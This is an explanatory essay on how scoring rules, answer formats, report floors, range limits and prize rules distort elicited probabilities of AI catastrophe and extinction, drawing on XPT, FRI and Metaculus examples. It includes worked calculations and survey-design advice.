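# How limits on scores, scales and payoffs distort estimates of extreme AI risk

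## Probability forecasts, scores and four kinds of limit

Estimates of extreme AI risk are probabilities that people give for events such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They come from surveys, expert panels, forecasting tournaments and interviews, and the published figures differ by several orders of magnitude. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, AI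 experts' final forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%. The final forecast of superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate short-run forecasts, was 0.38%.

Some of this is plain disagreement about AI. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the "skeptical" ones at 0.12%, a gap of more than 160-fold. The wording of the question is unlikely to explain this gap, because both sides answered the same question and hardly moved towards each other despite spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic. Other differences come from definitions and dates. Extinction is a narrower event than disempowerment, and a question that stops at 2100 leaves out everything later.

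But part of the spread may come from how people were asked and rewarded. The most striking evidence is a survey of the general public that accompanied the XPT. Respondents first put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. FRI then showed the same group eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, as FRI's research director Ezra Karger recounts in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Respondents had learned nothing new about AI, yet their estimate shrank by a factor of 600,000, which is far larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

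### Belief, report and score

A forecaster's belief, q, is the probability she assigns to an event, and her report, p, is the probability she states. Nobody else can observe q, so the organiser of a forecasting exercise tries to make reporting q her best option, usually with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the report and the outcome into a number. Before the outcome is known, she can only compare reports by their expected score, which is q times the score she would get if the event happened plus (1 − q) times the score she would get if it did not.

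Some natural-looking scoring formulas reward forecasters for reporting probabilities more extreme than the ones they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on the forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six expects a score of 0.72 if she reports one in six, 0.80 if she reports 5%, and 0.83 if she reports zero.

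A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

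Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm. A lower Brier score is better, with 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst. The log score is zero at best and otherwise negative, so higher is better. (Many statisticians put a minus sign in front of it and treat it as a penalty, which changes nothing of substance.) The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

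Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. The table gives her scores for four possible reports.

| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 | −∞ | 0.00 | −∞ |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.170 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.545 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.500 |
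| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.170 | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.526 |

Honest reporting gives the best expected score under both rules, whatever the forecaster believes. The expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second, the squared gap between report and belief, is zero only when p = q. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the score is highest at p = q.

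### What the argument for honesty takes for granted

This argument assumes that the forecaster can enter any number between 0 and 1, that her score counts in full however bad it gets, that she wants the best average score rather than first place or prize money, and that she values a point equally whether or not the event happens. Real exercises break each of these conditions, usually for good practical reasons, and each broken condition corresponds to a kind of limit.

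Limits on the answer take effect before any scoring. The response scale is the form in which people answer, such as a percentage, odds of "1 in X", a slider or a set of bins. If it offers only whole percentages, a forecaster who believes 0.1% has to choose between 0% and 1%. A report floor is the smallest probability a forecaster may enter. Metaculus, for example, limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. For questions about a quantity, such as a date, a death toll or a cost, the question range limits answers in the same way. If the highest value on a question about deaths is 100 million, someone who fears a billion cannot express that.

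A loss cap limits the score itself. For example, an organiser who uses the log score might count anything worse than −4.61 as −4.61, the score for reporting 1% on an event that happens.

A prize can have a limit even when the score behind it has none. Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by their summed Peer scores, which compare each forecaster's log scores with those of the others, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Anyone with a negative sum gets nothing, so a slightly bad record and a disastrous one both earn nothing. A prize for first place has the same limit. Basing a prize on a proper score does not by itself keep forecasters honest. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores, which meteorologists use to express a forecaster's average score relative to a reference forecast, are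 generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The remaining limit is that a payment has value only in some states of the world. A forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction could not collect her winnings. Economists would call such a reward survival-contingent, meaning that it is paid, or has value, only if the catastrophe does not happen.

### Why 0.1% is harder than 30%

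Suppose a forecaster, after thinking it over, believes there is a 0.1% chance, or 1 in 1,000, that AI will cause a catastrophe before a stated deadline. This example uses the XPT's definition of an AI catastrophe, which is that AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years. The same tournament defined AI extinction as AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people.

Such a forecaster is realistic. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The exact probability matters. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a 0.1% probability means at least 800,000 expected deaths. A 1% probability means at least 8 million and 0% means none, yet all three probabilities are practically the same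 point on a chart from 0% to 100%.

A second forecaster, who believes that a party has a 30% chance of winning an election, loses nothing on a scale of whole percentages, and even a belief of 30.4% would be rounded only trivially. The first forecaster, who believes the risk is 0.1%, must report either 0% or 1%, which is ten times her belief. A floor of 0.1% would leave her forecast unchanged, but it would raise the forecast of somebody slightly more sceptical, or a forecast for a question with a nearer deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median forecast of 0.01%, from four leading AI models, for an AI catastrophe within twelve months. A 0.1% floor would have raised that figure tenfold.

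The loss cap of −4.61 separates the two cases just as sharply. At a belief of 30%, an honest report has an expected log score of −0.611. With the cap, a report of zero scores −4.61 instead of minus infinity if the event happens, but its expected score is −1.382, so the honest report is still clearly better. At a belief of 0.1%, the order reverses. The honest report would have scored −6.91 in a catastrophe without the cap, so both reports now score −4.61 if one happens. Zero scores slightly better if nothing happens, which gives it an expected score of −0.0046, compared with −0.0056 for the honest report. The difference is tiny, as score differences tend to be at probabilities near zero, but it favors the dishonest report.

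When forecasters compete for a prize, a contest on a single question can distort a 30% forecast too. If two people both believe 30% and one of them reports 29%, she beats the other seven times in ten. Ordinary tournaments avoid this problem by asking many questions. Suppose there are 100 independent questions and a forecaster divides each of her probabilities by ten. If she believes 30% throughout and reports 3%, she gains about 0.33 log points on each of the roughly 70 events that don't happen and loses 2.30 on each of the 30 or so that do. She ends up some 46 points behind a forecaster with the same beliefs who reports them honestly. If she believes 0.1% and reports 0.01%, she gains only 0.0009 points for each event that doesn't happen. But there is a 90% chance that none of the hundred events happens, and then she finishes just ahead of the honest forecaster. Otherwise she loses heavily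 on points, but the most she can lose is the prize.

Assurances that rely on large numbers of questions may therefore not hold when the events are rare. Metaculus considers its prize rule effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, given enough independent questions. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the gains from misreporting under one common skill score become negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A hundred questions are plenty when each event has a 30% chance of happening, but very few when each has a 0.1% chance. Questions about AI catastrophe are also hardly independent, since a single catastrophe could settle many of them at once.

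Survival-contingent payoffs do not quite fit the pattern, because the problem they create depends more on the event than on the probability assigned to it. If a reward is worthless after a catastrophe, only the "no" outcome affects the forecaster's expected reward, and her best report is zero whether she believes the probability is 0.1% or 30%. Ordinary forecasting seldom has this problem because forecasters can still spend their winnings after an election or a rainstorm. Many forecasters give such catastrophes very small probabilities, so a report near zero looks sincere.

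### What it pays to say, and what the form suggests

All of these calculations assume a forecaster who knows her belief to a tenth of a percentage point and chooses the report that would serve her best. We call the resulting distortions incentive effects. We can calculate them from the rules, but we need an experiment to find out how many people respond to them.

Psychological effects can distort an estimate even when no scoring rule applies. A person may have only a sense that the risk is small, with no settled number in mind, and may then be influenced by the answers offered. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He also recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but, when pressed for her probability of extinction, said about 15%. She was not being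 scored, so a scoring rule is an unlikely explanation for that figure. The drop in the public's estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million is also a psychological effect, because a list of reference events changes what people compare the risk with but not how their answers are scored.

In published data, the two kinds of effect are often hard to separate from each other and from other influences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, while the researchers' median was 5%. The audience chose from bins, whereas the researchers typed in a number, and this may have affected the answers. But the audience was also self-selected, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had progressed for more than two years between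 the surveys, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the bins.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT made particularly extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they were less likely to face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. If so, a weak incentive allowed a psychological bias to affect the forecasts, and the effect can't be attributed to only one of them. The finding is also compatible with a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

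Difficulty in judging small probabilities and incentives to misreport them need different remedies. A better scoring formula does little for a forecaster who cannot tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and training in small probabilities will not help one who understands them but earns more by reporting zero. Limits on scales and payoffs can also push reports in opposite directions within one exercise. A slider marked in whole percentages may lead a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% to report 1%, while a loss cap on the same question makes 0% her best report. Readers could not tell from a published figure of 1% or 0% that her actual estimate was 0.1%.

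## Choosing the response scale for small probabilities

An organiser can choose from six common response formats. A respondent may type a whole percentage, type a percentage with any number of decimals, drag a marker along a linear slider, drag it along a logarithmic one (where each step multiplies the probability instead of adding to it), fill in the X in "1 in X", or tick one of several bins. The table shows how each format records two beliefs, the running example's 0.1% and the public's median for AI extinction in FRI's second survey, which was 1 in 30 million. Both sliders have 500 steps, and the logarithmic one runs from 1 in a billion to certainty.

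| Form of answer | Smallest answer above zero | A belief of 0.1% becomes | A belief of 1 in 30 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 1% | 0% or 1% | 0% or 1% |
| Free decimals | no limit | 0.1% | 0.0000033% |
| Linear slider | 0.2% | 0% or 0.2% | 0% or 0.2% |
| Logarithmic slider | 1 in 1 billion | about 0.1% | about 1 in 30 million |
| "1 in X" | no limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 million |
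| Five equal bins, read at their midpoints | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Free decimals, the logarithmic slider and "1 in X" let respondents record the two beliefs as different answers, but each format can lead to mistakes. Someone who types 0.001 into a percentage box, meaning one in a thousand, has entered a hundredth of the probability she intended. "1 in X" is awkward for probabilities above one half (80% is 1 in 1.25), and a larger X means a smaller risk. A logarithmic slider has no zero, so the organiser must choose its lowest value.

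The meaning of a zero also depends on the instructions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 0% for respondents as certainty that something is not the case or will never occur. On a scale of whole percentages, that instruction would leave our forecaster no answer below 1%. Without it, a zero may mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with". According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the XPT's extinction forecasts, depending on the risk, were exactly zero, and superforecasters supplied at least two-thirds of those zeros.

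### Two answers from the same public

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) survey of the public covered 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When FRI asked for percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. That was close to the 6% given by the XPT's experts and well above the superforecasters' 1%, both reported in FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The public's median for AI extinction later fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

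In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. FRI first showed them ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than 5%. The median respondent also rated AI extinction as three times less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

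The lower figures may not be the public's real opinion. Superforecasters in the XPT put extinction by 2100 from non-human causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's second answer, for all causes together, is about 650 times lower. Few respondents can have had a reason for such confidence. An example like the presidential baby may have suggested to them what number to give for a very unlikely event.

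FRI changed both the unit and the examples, and respondents were considering the question for a second time, so the survey cannot show which of these moved the answers. Readers commenting on FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the unit would matter even with few examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might then choose 0.1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. Another reader expected the examples of rare events to matter more, and suggested showing the same examples in percentages, or using "1 in X" with ordinary events such as rolling a five with a die.

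Asking for percentages alone did not prevent people from giving tiny answers. In the first survey, the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least half the respondents entered that or less. Their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. People could evidently use decimals, but most didn't for the later dates.

### Whether experts are less affected

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the same announcement, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the average graduate. A critic accepted both points but replied that the effect could still be large. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction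 would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, reversing the order of the two groups. Even a tenfold reduction in the experts' estimates alone would bring them down to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters'.

The individual forecasts give the employee's view some support. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, so superforecasters clearly did not feel confined to the range from 1% to 99%. Nearly all the AI experts gave at least 1 in 1,000 for 2100, but their forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. That pattern could reflect a sincere belief that the danger grows with time, or a habit of thinking in percentages that the experts drop only when the deadline is very close.

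The form of a question affects even AI experts' answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked AI experts about future milestones in two ways. Some questions fixed a probability and asked for the year by which the event would be that likely, and others fixed the year and asked for the probability. A consistent person's answers to both kinds would lie on the same curve, but the experts' answers did not on any of the prediction questions. The researchers averaged the two sets of answers. The questions were about dates, and the fixed-probability version used probabilities of 10% or more, so the results don't show how large the effect is at 0.1%, though they make it hard to assume that it is zero.

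### Compression

Even when a scale allows any number, people's judgments tend to be too close together. Much of the evidence comes from studies that ask participants to estimate the number of deaths each year from each of up to 41 causes. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, analysed eleven such datasets from three countries, dating from 1978 to 2020. On a log-log plot of judged against true frequencies, accurate judgments would lie on a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes in these datasets ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, with a median of 0.48.

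With a slope of b, people judge a cause of death that is k times as common as another to be only k^b times as common. At the median slope, they judge a thousandfold difference to be 28-fold. They overstate the frequency of rare causes, understate that of common ones, and are right on average at some frequency in between.

Suppose judgments of catastrophic risk followed the same pattern, with a crossing point at 10%. An event with a true probability of 0.1% would then receive an estimate of

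0.1 × (0.001 / 0.1)^0.48 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

The estimate would be 1.4% at the shallowest slope in the data and 0.36% at the steepest. With the median slope, a true probability of 30% would produce an estimate of 17%, an error of less than a factor of two.

Correcting published estimates by running the formula backwards gives results that depend on the crossing point, which nobody knows for AI risk. A crossing point of 10% would lower the public's 2% estimate to 0.35%, while one of 1% would raise it to 4.2%. The formula also fits the data loosely. After allowing for compression, Pitcan still found relative errors of 79% to 197%, even in the aggregated answers of 39 to 85 people. He regards these errors as an upper bound for the noise when experts judge the relative plausibility of their own examples, since recalling the frequencies of 41 unrelated causes of death is harder.

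The death data also does not show whether people hold compressed beliefs or compress them when they answer, and a better response scale can only help with the second problem. Asking the question may itself change the belief. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a "Heisenberg effect", in which people tend to ignore tiny probabilities until a question draws attention to them and then give them too much weight.

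One of their remedies is to break a compound event into a tree of conditional steps, so that forecasters have fewer tiny probabilities to judge. Our forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI systems gain dangerous capabilities before the deadline, 10% that they then escape control, and 10% that this leads to deaths on the required scale. The product is 0.1%, and she never had to judge a probability below 10%. But errors multiply too, so if she overstates each step by half, at 15%, the product is 0.34%. The tree must also cover every route to catastrophe, or the total will be too low.

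### What bins suggest

Wide bins lose information about small probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used bins 20 points wide and counted each answer as the midpoint of its bin. A person who believes the risk is 0.1% ticks 0–20%, and the analysis counts her answer as 10%, a hundred times her actual estimate. An estimate of 19% also counts as 10%. Even if every respondent thought catastrophe impossible, the average would be 10%.

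Scoring each answer range at its midpoint inflates the average more when more people are near zero. If 90 people in an audience of 100 believe 0.1% and ten believe 50%, their true average is 5.1%, but the midpoints give 14%. In the Harvard survey, midpoints can shift the average by at most 10 points in either direction, so the published mean of 50.5% stands for a true mean of the ticked answers between 40.5% and 60.5%. Midpoints therefore explain little of the gap between that mean and the 16.2% mean among AI researchers who typed their own numbers.

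Bins may also have changed which answers people wanted to give. Psychologists use the term partition dependence for the tendency of judged probabilities to vary with how a question divides up the possibilities. A person who is unsure starts from an even split across the options and adjusts too little. A simple model gives the even split a small weight w, so that with n options the report is

p = (1 − w) × q + w / n.

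Suppose the weight w is 5%. A forecaster who believes the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% would report 2.6% when the choice is between catastrophe and no catastrophe, 1.1% when catastrophe is one of five outcomes, and 0.6% when it is one of ten. A forecaster who believes 30% would report 31%, 29.5% and 29% in the same three cases. The 5% is an assumption, but a weight that makes a negligible difference to an election forecast can multiply the estimate of a catastrophe many times over.

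A list of answer bins can influence estimates in a similar way. Five equal bins between 0% and 100% make 50% look like the middle of the reasonable range, while a list such as "below 0.001%, 0.001–0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, above 10%" makes 0.1% look ordinary. No list is neutral, but the second at least lets respondents report small probabilities.

Small probabilities are also awkward to enter when several answers must add up to 100%. AI researchers have been asked to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who wants to give that outcome a one-in-a-million chance has to type 0.0001% and make the other entries add up to 99.9999%, so rounding to 0% or 1% is much easier.

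### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The choice of options caused a public argument in November 2025, when FRI released the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers monthly surveys about the future of AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For one question, panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. FRI presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

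A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected slower progress had no way to say so. One of the white paper's authors replied that these respondents should still choose the slow scenario, because it was the "best matching" option. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that FRI had not designed the question to capture extreme possibilities. This is a fair defence of the question as a rough sorting of opinion, but it means that the slow scenario's 28% includes everything from modest progress to none.

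The critic's other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. If the second panelist reported the most likely share instead of the average, she would answer 0%. If she thought the chance was 0.1%, the average would be 0.1% and the most likely share would still be 0%, so readers could not interpret her answer without knowing which of the two she meant.

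The author maintained that the results could be read as the probability that reality best matches a scenario, and said that relying on the panel's later verdict made it possible to reward good answers to a question with no objective resolution. But the author agreed that the presentation needed qualifying. By early December the Forecasting Research Institute had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

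During the exchange, the critic cited the 750,000-fold gap in FRI's public survey as proof of how much wording can matter. The author answered that the gap reflected the difficulty of measuring low probabilities, which is a separate issue from how a question is phrased. The distinction is reasonable, since nobody would expect 23% to fall to one in several million on another form. But phrasing can also have large effects in the middle of the scale. *Is it so much to ask* points out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for AI that matches humans on all tasks and 2116 for full automation of human labor, although a job is more or less a collection of tasks.

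### Choosing a format and testing it

In a post on next steps after the XPT, Avital Morris and FRI proposed testing whether top forecasters can compare tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. They also suggested asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The LEAP author said in November 2025 that the panel included tests of framing and answer format, and that results would follow.

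Until such tests settle the matter, the choice depends on who is answering. For experts and practised forecasters, free decimals are probably the best default, especially if the form shows each entry in both units before accepting it ("0.1%, or 1 in 1,000"). Free decimals impose no limit, and showing both units catches fractions typed into a percentage box. A logarithmic slider gives every power of ten equal space and is quicker to use, but its lower end and starting position may influence people. The "1 in X" format suits questions where nearly everyone's estimate is well below 10%. Whole percentages and linear sliders are poor for catastrophes, though they are fine for elections. Bins make sense when people would otherwise refuse to give a number, provided the bins are narrow near zero and the organiser publishes the counts instead of an average of midpoints.

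Comparisons with familiar risks may help members of the public who have no number in mind. If the possible range covers eight orders of magnitude, three questions that each halve it on a logarithmic scale will narrow it to one order of magnitude. The first comparison may still act as an anchor, so it should vary between respondents.

A split-sample check shows how much the response format affects the answers. The organiser randomly assigns respondents to different formats and keeps the event, deadline and background text identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three extinction questions, but one version added a limit of 100 years and another covered only extinction caused by a failure to control AI, so any difference between the answers could reflect a real difference between the events.

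To separate the effects of the two changes in FRI's public survey, an organiser would need four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples, and "1 in X" with examples. The examples must be the same in both units, so that death by lightning appears as 0.00033% for one group and 1 in 300,000 for the other. A fifth group could see examples of common events only, to test whether any list lowers the estimates or only a list of rare events does.

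The groups need not be enormous if the aim is to detect large effects. The analysis should compare logarithms of the answers, since an average of raw percentages mostly reflects the few highest ones. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the answers in powers of ten and d is the difference to be detected, also in powers of ten. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the XPT, the 95th percentile of nonzero extinction forecasts was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th, depending on the risk, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 if the logarithms are roughly normal. A tenfold effect then requires about 40 people per group, and a twofold effect about 440. The XPT had 80 experts, so dividing them between two formats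 could have revealed a tenfold effect. Zeros have no logarithm, and the organiser should report their share in each group separately.

Averaging the formats does not resolve a disagreement between them, because the result depends on the type of average. The public's two estimates for extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, have an ordinary average of 1% and a geometric mean of 0.0026%, which is almost 400 times lower. The results are more informative if researchers publish the median for each format and decide before any answers come in which one will be the headline figure.

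## Setting the range for dates, deaths and damages

The organiser of a question about a quantity has to decide where the range of possible answers ends. A closed range treats its highest value as the largest possible outcome, so forecasters must put all their probability at or below it. An open range lets them put some probability above the top without saying how far above. A list of bins does the same if its last bin has no upper limit, such as "more than $1 trillion".

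A death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so a closed range that ends there excludes nothing. If the range stops at 100 million, an AI catastrophe, meaning more than 800 million deaths, falls into the same top bin as much smaller disasters. Suppose our forecaster gives 0.4% to everything above 100 million, including her 0.1% for the catastrophe. An analyst who counts that bin as 100 million deaths gets 400,000 expected deaths from it. The forecaster's probabilities imply at least 1.1 million, with at least 800,000 from the catastrophe and 300,000 from the smaller disasters.

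Dates have no upper limit, because an event may never happen. A closed range forces forecasters to say that it will happen by the last date, while an open one combines "later" with "never". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 in one survey to 2116 in the next. On an open range ending in 2100, both medians would have been "after 2100", hiding the 48-year shift.

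### Half the damage in 0.05% of cases

Damages are the hardest case, because a few enormous losses can account for much of the total. Suppose the damage from some kind of AI accident is at least $1 billion and follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with very large extremes, with an exponent of 1.1. The chance that the loss exceeds x billion dollars is then

P(loss > x) = x^(−1.1).

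The expected loss is 1.1 / (1.1 − 1) = 11, or $11 billion. If an analyst counts every loss above $c billion as $c billion, the expected loss falls to 1 + 10 × (1 − c^(−0.1)) billion dollars.

| Losses capped at | Chance of a larger loss | Expected loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 7.9% | $3.1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.63% | $4.7 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | $6.0 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.004% | $7.0 billion |
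| $100 trillion | 0.0003% | $7.8 billion |
| no cap | – | $11 billion |

A cap of $1 trillion affects one accident in 2,000 and removes almost half of the expected loss. Losses above $1 trillion average $11 trillion in this model, so counting each of them as $1 trillion understates them by an average of $10 trillion. Because only one accident in 2,000 is affected, the expected loss per accident falls by $5 billion. The analyst could count the last bin as $11 trillion instead, but only if she already knew the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that covers the most extreme outcomes.

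Past losses would help little in finding that shape, because a record of 1,000 accidents has a 61% chance of containing none above $1 trillion. Small errors in the exponent also matter. With an exponent of 1.05, the chance of exceeding $1 trillion rises only from 0.05% to 0.07%, but the expected loss nearly doubles, to $21 billion.

The Pareto model assigns too much probability to the largest losses, since no accident can destroy more than exists. But even if losses stop at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the expected loss is 31% higher than with a range that stops at $1 trillion.

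### Metaculus' limits on a curve

On Metaculus, forecasters answer such questions with a probability density, a curve showing how their probability is spread along the range. A flat curve has a height of 1. Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height everywhere to prevent extreme log scores, and caps the curve at about 35. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat curve. Because of the added 0.01, the worst possible Baseline score for a quantity is −230, compared with −897 for a yes-or-no question.

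Metaculus' documentation for programmers expresses these limits in steps. The range has 200 steps, and each must hold between 0.005% and 20% of the probability. Bots could put 59% into a single step until Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that they would get the same 20% limit as people.

Whether the upper limit on each step's probability matters depends on how the steps are spaced. If 200 equal steps run from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the first covers losses up to about $6 billion. In the Pareto example, that step should hold 86% of the probability, but a forecaster is allowed to put at most 20% there. On a logarithmic axis, where each step ends 3.5% higher than it starts, no step needs more than 4%.

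The lower limit of 0.005% on each of the 200 steps adds up to 1% of the probability, spread evenly along the axis. On a logarithmic axis from $1 billion to $1 trillion, that 1% adds about $1.4 billion to the expected loss. If the organiser extends the axis to $100 trillion to capture the tail, the same 1% adds about $87 billion, eight times the true expected loss. Anyone who calculates an average from such a curve should subtract the added 1% first.

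If the top of the range is open, forecasters must put a probability of at least 0.1% above it, which is double the correct figure in the Pareto example. If an analyst then counts losses above the range at their true average of $11 trillion, the expected loss comes out at $16.5 billion instead of $11 billion. If the top is closed, forecasters can't put any probability above the range. When an outcome lands above an open-topped range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster put there, so two forecasters with the same total get the same score even if one expected $2 trillion and the other expected $50 trillion.

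These rules also affect our forecaster if the organiser asks her when an AI catastrophe will happen, on a range that runs from today to the deadline, with an open top for later dates. She wants to put 0.1% inside the range and 99.9% above it. But the 200 steps inside the range must hold at least 1% in total, so she has to report at least ten times the probability she believes. The same site would have accepted 0.1% on a yes-or-no question.

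In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus advises question writers to use open bounds if there is even a small chance of a result outside the range, and to make the range no wider than necessary. This is good advice for most questions, because a narrower range gives finer steps. But for the accident losses, a range up to $1 trillion covers 99.95% of outcomes, while losses above it account for half of the expected damage.

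### How little a wrong tail costs

A forecaster who has room to describe the tail may still have little reason to describe it well. The usual score for a forecast of a quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the quantity, in this case billions of dollars.

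Suppose Anna reports the true Pareto distribution, while Ben reports the same one up to $1 trillion and puts the remaining 0.05% at exactly $1 trillion. Ben leaves out almost half of the expected damage, but his expected score is only 0.0002 worse than Anna's 9.17, a difference of one part in 44,000. This difference is the area under (x^(−1.1))² beyond x = 1,000, and it is small because the score squares probabilities that are already tiny. Even after a loss of $10 trillion, Anna would score about 9,988 and Ben about 9,990.

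The problem is not peculiar to the CRPS. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule (given some technical conditions) a forecast with the wrong tail can come as close as one likes to the expected score of the truth. Their argument starts with the true distribution, G, and any distribution H with a heavier tail, meaning that it gives far more probability to extreme outcomes. A forecaster reports a mixture of the two, with a small weight w on H. Because the rule is proper, the mixture's expected score is worse than the truth's by at most

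w / (1 − w) × K,

where K depends on G and H but not on w. As w shrinks, the gap shrinks towards zero. But sufficiently far out, H dominates the mixture however small its weight, so the tail stays wrong.

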